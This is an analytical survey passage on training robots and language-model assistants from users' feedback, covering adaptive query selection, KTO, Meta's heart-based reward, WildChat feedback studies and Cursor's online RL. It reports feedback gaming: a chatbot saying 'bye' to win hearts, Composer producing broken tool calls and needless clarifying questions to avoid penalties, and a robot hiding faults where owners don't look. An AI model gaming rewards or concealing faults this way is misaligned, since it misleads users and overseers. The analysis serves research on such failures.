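Sparing users can also conflict with keeping them interested. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), a longer account of the project, explains that Cobot acted only every few minutes to avoid irritating people, which limited how fast it could learn. Isbell and colleagues expected users to stop training it unless they soon saw an effect. They didn't test this, but if they were right, showing users what their last report changed may raise response rates more than another reminder would.

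### Choosing the question

Asking users gets answers sooner than waiting for their reports, but many of the answers are of little use. If side effects occur in one situation in twenty, asking about 20 randomly chosen situations has a 36% chance of finding none. Adaptive feedback selection chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of feedback to ask for. Anand and Saisubramanian introduced it in 2024 and expanded it with three colleagues in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* in 2026. The robot learns a penalty function from the answers, and mixing forms of feedback can reduce the bias from relying on a single form.

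The robot begins by sorting situations into clusters with similar features, so that all the places with a rug might form one cluster and all those with bare floor another. In each round it picks a fixed number of situations to ask about, spread evenly over the clusters at first. When the answers come in, it compares them with what its model had predicted before the round. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

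D(p‖q) = Σ p(l)·log[p(l) / q(l)],

where the sum runs over three labels l: no side effect, a mild one and a severe one. For a given situation, p(l) is the share of the robot's actions that have label l according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share that the model predicted. The divergence is zero if the shares are equal, and grows as they move apart.

In the next round, the robot asks more questions about clusters where the predictions were wrong. If the average divergences in three clusters are 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, and the robot can ask about ten situations, it asks about six from the first, three from the second and one from the third. It asks at least one question about each cluster, because otherwise it could not find out that it was wrong about a cluster it considered safe.

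Comparing shares can miss wrong predictions. Suppose the robot has four possible actions, and the user objects only to pushing left, but the model predicts an objection only to pushing right. In both cases one action in four is unacceptable, so the divergence is zero and the robot detects no error. Comparing the labels action by action would catch it.

The robot then chooses the form f in which to ask, such as approval, a correction, a ranking of two actions or a demonstration. It picks the form with the highest

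score(f) = ψ(f) / [V(f)·C(f)] + √[log t / (n(f) + ε)].

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the user will answer in form f, and C(f) is the effort it takes. t is the round number, and n(f) is the number of times the user has already answered in that form. The second term is a bonus for forms the robot has seldom used, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero in that term.

V(f), which Anand and Saisubramanian misleadingly call the information gain, measures the mismatch that remains after the robot retrains its model on the latest answers. The robot calculates it as the average divergence between those answers and the retrained model's predictions. V(f) is in the denominator, so a form of feedback scores higher when less mismatch remains. Suppose the user is equally likely to approve or to rank, and both take the same effort. If approvals leave a mismatch of 0.1 and rankings leave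 0.4, the first term is four times as large for approvals.

This makes some sense, since a small mismatch means the model could fit the answers. But the mismatch is also small when the answers only confirm what the model already predicted, so the robot may keep using a form of question it learns little from. The bonus for neglected forms reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Effort strongly influences the choice. Suppose a user answers 90% of approval queries at an effort of 1 and 60% of requests for corrections at an effort of 3. If approvals leave a mismatch of 0.2, the first term for approvals is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Without the bonus, the robot would ask for a correction only if corrections left a mismatch below about 0.044.

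After each round, the robot retrains its model and starts again. It stops when it uses up its budget or when the divergence between the feedback and the retrained model falls below a threshold. An unanswered query uses as much of the budget as an answered one, which is fair because both interrupt the user. The threshold is less reliable because it measures only whether the model agrees with the user's answers, so a model that has learned a tired user's mistakes would also meet it.

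Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any answer a user gives is immediate and accurate. They also keep ψ constant, so their formula accounts for effort but not fatigue, and the modeled user is as likely to answer the sixtieth query as the first. They say the method could let ψ vary with the situation, but that an accurate estimate might be hard to get.

### Fewer side effects, longer routes

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation on three tasks. A robot crossed a city where it could damage grass, crossed a room where it could break vases, or pushed a box over hazard zones. The robot could make the box harmless by wrapping it first, which took one extra step. The comparison methods included always asking for the least burdensome form of feedback, always asking for the form the user was most likely to provide, and asking about random situations. Another comparison method,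 reward inference, chooses the form of feedback by estimating how reliable the person's choices are.

Adaptive selection kept side effects as low as the other methods did, or lower. When the robot stopped early because its model matched the feedback, it did about as well as with its full budget of 400. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method reduces side effects without substantially affecting task performance, but their figures for the average cost of completing the task don't support the claim about performance.

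| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows every penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the city, the learning robot's trips cost 79% more than those of a robot that ignored side effects. The 2024 version of the study reported a cost of 49 for the same kind of task, considerably lower than in the published version. Some of the 79% increase is unavoidable, since limiting side effects added about 15 units even for a robot given every penalty. The learning robot's cost was another 13 units higher. Anand and Saisubramanian treat the fully informed robot's side effects as the lowest attainable, so those 13 units apparently did not reduce side effects any further.

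In the vase task, the cost rose by 46%, about as much as it would have with full knowledge. The claim is most plausible for the box task, where the cost rose by 21% and the standard errors were large enough that some of the increase could be chance. Reward inference produced shorter trips in all three tasks but caused more side effects, especially when the robot could not avoid side effects entirely.

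If someone is waiting for the robot, the total should also include the extra time its trips take. Suppose the owner in the earlier example waits for a delivery that used to take five minutes. Without a slack to cap the delay, a 79% increase would add about four minutes to her wait on each run, while learning to avoid the fault saves her three seconds.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

Anand and Saisubramanian studied how people cope with such questions in an experiment with a Kinova robot arm and 30 participants aged 18 to 72. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid box across a table to separate bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object with the box counted as a severe side effect. Hitting a fragile object with the toy, or a sturdy one with the box, counted as mild.

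Each participant first practised four forms of feedback. For approval, they watched a simulated action and clicked yes or no, and for ranking they chose the safer of two simulated actions. For a correction, they watched a simulated action and, if it was unsafe, moved the real arm by hand to a safe position. For a demonstration, they guided the arm from the start. After practising each form, they rated how likely they would be to respond to it and how much effort it took, and the robot used these ratings as its ψ and C.

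Everyone then trained the robot under four conditions, in an order that varied between participants: reward inference, the full method, a version of it that asked about random situations, and a version that asked only for demonstrations. After each condition, they watched the robot carry out what it had learned and filled in questionnaires.

| Condition | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
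|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

Choosing the situations and choosing the form both seem to matter, because removing either choice nearly tripled the penalty. Participants also rated the robot as significantly more competent under the full method than under either reduced version.

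The advantage over reward inference is much less certain. The full method's average penalty was 1.17 lower, but its standard error was 1.21. Reward inference had a standard error of zero, so its penalty was 5 with every participant, which equals one mild side effect on the scale used in the simulations. The full method's results varied so much that at least one participant's robot must have had a penalty of around 15. An owner might reasonably prefer one predictable mild collision to a lower average with an occasional bad outcome.

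The workload results are also weaker evidence than Anand and Saisubramanian suggest for the hypothesis that adaptive selection is less work than the alternatives. The only significant difference between conditions was between reward inference and the version with random situations, so the full method did not differ significantly from any other condition. Among the individual forms of feedback, approval was significantly less work than demonstration, at 2.11 against 2.62, and no other pair differed significantly. All these averages are near the low end of a seven-point scale, so the participants did not find any of it very tiring.

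Users were less impressed by the robot's choice of questions. On another seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, they gave the full method an average of 3.14 for asking about the situations they thought important and 3.79 for asking in the forms they preferred. Both averages lean slightly toward disagreement, although the study describes the questions as well aligned with users' preferences.

A session lasted about an hour, and each participant received a $15 gift card. They had come to the laboratory to answer questions, so the study can't show how many queries the same people would answer at home in the third week. The response probabilities were also the participants' own predictions, not a record of what they did.

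### What people say they would do

Predictions of this kind tend to be generous, so the main survey on the subject calls for caution. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes how researchers recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk for a preliminary questionnaire and invited 300 of them to take two further surveys. One was about a Roomba that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that drove fast over potholes or braked harshly at stop signs. They received 183 valid responses for each survey.

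The respondents were generally willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects, but wanted the system to reduce them as far as possible. They were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking areas where the system could operate safely, or rearranging the surroundings. Most would accept a slower system in return for fewer side effects, and were more willing to do so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian suggests this is because human drivers also take a longer route to avoid a bumpy road.

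These answers are useful for choosing a slack, since someone who already drives round potholes probably means it when they say they'd accept the detour. They are poor evidence of how many queries people would answer, because agreeing to a hypothetical request takes a few seconds and the respondents didn't face a robot repeating it every evening. Even among people who took surveys for payment, 117 of the 300 invited did not produce a valid response. The Cobot record is better evidence of sustained effort, and most Cobot users put in very little.

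### Learning when to stop asking

The stopping rule in adaptive feedback selection ends all questions at once. A robot could instead stop asking about ordinary doors while still asking about a busy crosswalk. Basich and colleagues designed competence-aware systems to decide separately, for each action in each situation, whether to keep asking.

The robot can carry out an action at four levels of autonomy. A person can do it manually, approve it beforehand, supervise it and step in if necessary, or leave the robot alone. The robot plans by choosing the combination of action and level with the lowest expected total cost. This total includes the cost of the task, the cost of operating at that level and the cost to the person, which the robot estimates from the responses it has learned to expect.

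A simplified case shows when such a robot should stop asking. Suppose a query about a certain door again takes 15 seconds of the owner's time, and opening the door against her wishes loses her five minutes. Asking saves her time on average as long as the probability that she would object is above 15/300, or 5%. If the robot starts with no data on her preferences, a standard estimate of this probability after k approvals and no objections is 1 / (k + 2). The estimate drops below 5% after the nineteenth approval. If an unwanted opening lost her an hour instead, the robot would have to keep asking until it had 239 approvals.

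Even then, the robot must ask permission before it tries a level of autonomy that the person hasn't yet allowed. Basich and colleagues call this rule gated exploration. They suggest strict initial limits where failure could do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

They tested the idea on a simulated campus delivery robot. It had to learn which doors it could open and which crosswalks it could use alone. But it couldn't detect the visibility at a crosswalk, and the meaning of a door's colour changed from building to building. When it repeated the same delivery, its actions divided among the four levels as follows.

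| Delivery | Person does it | Robot asks first | Person supervises | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot had stopped asking for approval by the end, but the person's involvement rose before it fell. The person took part in 58% of actions at the start and 88% after 25 deliveries, because the robot had replaced many of its questions with supervised attempts. A developer who tracked only the number of queries would have thought the burden was easing while the person was spending more time watching.

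The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to reach nearly the best level of autonomy everywhere it still went on its route. When it made deliveries between random rooms, it needed about 375 to reach that level across the whole campus. At 15 seconds per signal, that would take 69 and 94 minutes of someone's time. Basich and colleagues argue that this is not extra work, because every signal came from help that the robot needed anyway. That is fair for a delivery robot with an attendant, but less so for a household product whose owner expected it to work alone from the first day and would see each request as extra work.

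Sometimes the robot can't ask. In a second simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before entering the lane, it had to ask permission or let the person drive. Once it was in the lane, waiting for an answer would have been dangerous, so the car relied on the person to override it. This meant the person had to stay attentive throughout.

Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually settle on the best level of autonomy for each action if it keeps encountering every situation and the person's responses are consistent and stable. The best level depends on the person as well as the robot. If an owner underestimates the robot and keeps rejecting actions it could perform safely, it will go on relying on her. The robot may also stay dependent if it lacks a feature it needs to distinguish situations. For example, a robot that can push doors open but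 not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart, may never be allowed to open doors alone.

A change in the owner's wishes is harder to deal with, because the system receives no feedback when it acts without asking. If she puts down a new rug after the robot has stopped asking, its records won't show that the old approvals are out of date. An occasional query would reveal the change. A 15-second query every 50 runs would take up a tenth of the time that learning saves the owner in the earlier example.

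## Training text and code assistants on users' ratings and reactions

An assistant with millions of users needs far less feedback from each user than a household robot does. If it writes ten million messages a day and users react to one in a thousand, its developer gets 10,000 reactions a day, about three times as many as Cobot received in five months.

These assistants run on language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, set the probability of each possible next token and so determine the policy. Developers can use users' reactions to adjust the weights in two main ways. They can train the language model directly on answers that users marked good or bad, or they can train a second model to predict users' reactions and use its predictions as a reward for training the language model.

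### Training directly on good and bad labels

Many training methods need pairs of answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. Users usually see only one answer. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only that answer and a label. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀. For a request x and an answer y, it calculates

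r = ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It also estimates z, the average of r over answers that the model itself would give, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. The loss for each example is

- good answer: λ₊·[1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- bad answer: λ₋·[1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Training lowers the first loss by raising r for good answers and the second by reducing r for bad ones. Because of z, a good answer has to gain more than the model's typical answers do. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each kind of label counts. If users click thumbs-down ten times as often as thumbs-up, a developer can raise λ₊ so that complaints don't outweigh praise.

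The last setting, β, controls how soon the curve flattens. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, training pushes hardest on an answer that is as likely as it was at the start. Once every token of a 100-token answer has become 1.5 times as likely, r is about 40 and the push is only a fifteenth as strong. The flattening also weakens pushes in the other direction, so a thumbs-down has little effect on an answer that many other labels have already reinforced, whether it is a mistake or a genuine complaint.

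KTO works best when some outputs are labeled good and others bad. If a product has only a fault button, no outputs are labeled good unless the developer takes the risk of counting silence as approval.

Researchers had trained on single labels from people before KTO, with mixed results. In 2023, Suhr and Artzi reported a success with a collaborative game in which a player wrote instructions for a software agent, watched it carry them out, and signalled good or bad as it moved. The researchers converted the signals into rewards, retrained the agent and put it back into the game. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Suhr and Artzi also found the signals roughly as useful for training as demonstrations.

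Kreutzer and co-authors were less successful in 2018 with eBay shoppers' one-to-five-star ratings of translated text, which were too unreliable to improve the translation system significantly. They did improve it with implicit feedback from what shoppers did when searching across languages. A player who has just written an instruction knows what should happen next and wants it to happen, while a shopper rating a translation may not be able to read the original and gains nothing by rating it carefully. That probably explains much of the difference, and it suggests that feedback is more reliable when it comes from someone trying to get something done.

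### Predicting which answers will get a heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its own chatbot on users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold on an answer to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers checked how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each related to whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The researchers chose hearts, so the trial trained on praise and treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most of those answers can't have been faulty.

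They trained a language model to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart, given the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. The training data had a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, getting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages, more than most robot makers could hope to collect. Hearts are also about a hundred times more common in this data than in real use, so the model's scores are useful for ranking answers but are far too high as probabilities.

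The predicted heart was one of three rewards, and the other two came from models trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety throughout, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the heart reward.

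Meta then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the outcomes. Each of the three versions received at least a million prompts. All the results come from Meta itself.

| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
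| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The relative increases in hearts are 9.7% and 28%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent. But Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The real intervals are probably wider, so the 9.7% increase is doubtful, but the 28% increase is fairly secure.

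The increase came from feedback gaming, meaning behaviour that earns better feedback without being better. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot gained 280 hearts per million messages and said "bye" in about 21,000 more of them. It sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to users whose messages made no sense.

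Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, and they regard that version as a healthy balance. Still, its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and both trained versions ended their answers with about half as many questions as the untrained one. In one sample conversation, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People may want a warmer tone in those conversations, so some of the gain may be genuine.

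The heart predictor also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores. They found that safety and earning hearts tended to conflict, and the safety score fell in both trained versions. To prevent misplaced uses of "bye", they suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a farewell when the user is leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

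The predictor was more reliable as a test than as a reward. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. A developer could use such a score to block a bad release. But once the developer trains the chatbot on the score, the score may be high only because the chatbot says goodbye more often.

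### What users write after a bad answer

A user's next message often gives the reason for their reaction to an answer, which a heart or a thumbs-down doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 27% of user messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% of messages praised it. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were such renewed attempts.

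Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether users' feedback messages can improve a model. They used a language model to search for feedback in conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare language models. On conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the search missed 64% of the feedback messages, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, so much of the training data was wrong.

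Training a model on every answer that users praised would reinforce some unsafe answers. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS the researchers found many users praising the model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. Complaints were less suspect, since refusals made up under 3% of answers and were no more common among answers that drew complaints.

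Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method, KTO, used only whether the feedback was good or bad. In the others, a stronger model wrote new answers for the small models to copy, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat.

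| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

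KTO greatly improved Mistral, which started out weak, but barely helped Vicuna. With LMSYS data, it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Using the content of the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones, where copying answers to random requests worked best. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Most of the improvement came from the stronger model.

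Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got better results from similar data. They had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, and then trained it to prefer the rewrite. With r defined as in KTO, the loss for each pair is

−ln σ(β[r(rewrite) − r(original)]),

so training widens the gap between the two. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. In a test that used held-out conversations, another model judged the trained model's answers better than ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% before training.

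Most of that gain didn't depend on users' follow-ups. The same training with rewrites made from scratch, without the follow-ups, reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction-following, the model scored 35.2% when trained with the follow-ups and 34.7% without them, up from 20.9% before training. The follow-ups added about six points on the users' own conversations and almost nothing on the general test. Ten people who compared the trained model with the untrained one preferred the trained model 72.6% of the time, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

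The complaints were also written about different answers from the ones used in training. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the model Llama, so a user's "add some statistics" might follow an answer that already had some. In a separate experiment that came closer to fault reporting, the researchers built conversations in which a simulated user said only that a certain step of a mathematical solution seemed wrong. After training on these conversations, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had marked the wrong steps, so these reports were far more accurate than most users' would be.

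### Finding the words that caused the complaint

Even a clear complaint applies to a whole answer, although only part of it may be wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, treat this as a problem of credit assignment. Their method runs the same model twice over the answer it gave, first with the conversation as it was, then with the user's next message added. Each token yᵢ gets an advantage

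Aᵢ = ln π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − ln π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens),

where x is the conversation and o is the user's next message. In one of their examples, a user asks for "YES or NO" and the model answers "YES, water is wet". The user objects that the answer should have been yes or no only. Knowing this, the model would be much less likely to go on after "YES". If the probability of the next token falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in future. The method needs no labels and no separate reward model.

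The method also works when a message isn't feedback. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the advantages were close to zero, so training on it would have changed almost nothing. A system that must first sort messages into praise and complaints lacks this safeguard.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When it was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it scored 50.7 and 84.5%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but also lost a little on the hard prompts. These are small improvements from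 noisy data, and no real users tried the trained models. The method's developers acknowledge that it can't tell a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Why the results disagree

Most of these studies used a language model or a reward model to decide which answers were better, which may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting the condition from a command so that it erased every account. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with or without a message about the error. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the message and 86.3% without it.

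A strong language model then judged the two versions. When the larger model had fixed the error only in the version written with feedback, the judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time. In the earlier comparison between the original and the damaged answer, a judge had chosen the original at least 96% of the time. An error is harder to spot among many changes of wording and layout than when it is the only difference. The judge also did worse on errors that the larger model couldn't fix without help, so it tends to miss the cases where the user's knowledge is most useful.

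On real conversations the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of such cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are much less reliable than those for the planted errors. To decide whether an answer was fixed, another model checked whether it did what the user had asked for, which favours the version written with that request in view. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's, with a kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows that feedback helps a model repair an existing answer, but not how much feedback improves later answers.

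Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the message gave away, which bears directly on the fault button.

| Message about the error | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare report gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction, which is a lot for one click. However, every report here was true, and real users would sometimes click by accident or to complain about a matter of taste.

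The second kind is common. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model which real complaints should apply to everyone who made the same request, it accepted only 47.9%. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful for their next recipe, but a model that learned from it would give everyone vegan pasta recipes. Jin and colleagues filtered out such noise by using a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 without it.

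That is the largest effect of any single choice in the study. But if reward models miss the same repairs as the judge did, the filter removes some of the examples a model could learn most from. It would be worth having people check a sample of the rejected rewrites.

### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers constantly react to code suggestions as part of their work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on these reactions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

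Suggestions that nobody wants are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% could use 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

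Training then makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The calculation is correct only for suggestions that the current model made, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and collect reactions to its suggestions. At the time of the post, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative and there were the same number of opportunities for suggestions, the number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54, down from 75. The post doesn't describe how Cursor made the comparison, so changes in the users or their work could account for part of the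 difference.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version of the method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user ignores it for ten seconds or types something else. Ignoring a suggestion is fairly good evidence that the programmer doesn't want it, because it appears right where they are working. The reported results don't test this, because the developers had too few users and used a language model to score the suggestions and supply the reward. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training software works but not that programmers would like the suggestions.

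### A new model every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs on request, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor retrains it on users' reactions.

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and records billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
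2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to increase those rewards.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, this speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Because the cycle is so short, the tests in step 4 have to catch any new fault within hours.

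Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, the share of users' follow-ups that expressed dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post doesn't give a sample size or margin of error, and it doesn't specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 5% of follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 4.84%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 1.87%.

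It's also hard to say what made users happier. A faster agent annoys people less even if its code is no better. And users will keep more of an agent's edits if it attempts only easy ones, so the first figure means little without the number of edits attempted, which the post doesn't give for this test.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a finished task earns +1 and a failed one −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of finishing. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call gets no reward at all. Training made real attempts at hard tasks less likely but did not make broken calls less likely, so Composer came to produce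 them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward. In the example above, a reward of −1 would make a broken call worse than a real attempt.

The second problem was harder to spot because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and edit. The editing rate fell, and Jackson and colleagues say it would have dropped steeply if they had not changed the reward.

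They changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate but did not give the new formula. One solution would be to reduce the reward for each question according to the time it takes the user, as in the earlier calculation for the robot.

Tab's simplified reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is harmless because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. The same zero is a loophole for an agent, which can answer a request for an edit with a question and leave the user without the edit.

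Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than with a simulator, since people with work to do notice when it doesn't get done. They describe each trick as, in effect, a bug report on the training system. This seems too optimistic about the needless questions, which Cursor discovered by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The rewards Cursor had built from users' reactions were encouraging those questions.

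## When the system learns to avoid the report and not the fault

Composer's needless questions earned it better feedback without better work. A fault button can go wrong in the same way because training on reports only affects faults that somebody reports. If nobody presses the button by mistake,

report rate = fault rate × noticing rate.

Consider three invented policies for a floor robot.

| Policy | Fault rate | Noticing rate | Report rate |
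|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives fast across the open floor | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| B: drives slowly across the open floor | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| C: drives fast behind the furniture | 15% | 20% | 3% |

A learner that is penalized for each report and nothing else picks C, although C causes three times as many faults as B. It picks C as long as owners notice fewer than 26.7% of C's faults. At 26.7%, B and C draw the same number of reports.

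The robot doesn't need to intend any of this. Suppose a developer has 1,000 robots using each policy and withdraws every robot at its first report. After 100 runs, about 65 robots remain, of which 48 use C, 17 use B and probably none use A. The average report rate has dropped from 5% to 3.3%, while the average fault rate has risen from 10% to 12.4%. No robot has learned anything, but the developer has selected the ones whose faults are hard to see. Training has much the same effect on a single robot. It makes actions that drew reports less likely but doesn't discourage actions whose damage nobody found, so a robot that bumps into things all over the house may end up bumping into them only where nobody looks.

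### Checking the runs that nobody reported

A developer can detect this by auditing a random sample of the runs in which users reported no fault. For 1,000 runs of each policy, the figures would be as follows.

| Policy | Reported faults | Unreported faults | Runs without a report | Faults expected in an audit of 100 such runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 920 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 960 | 1 |
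| C | 30 | 120 | 970 | 12 |

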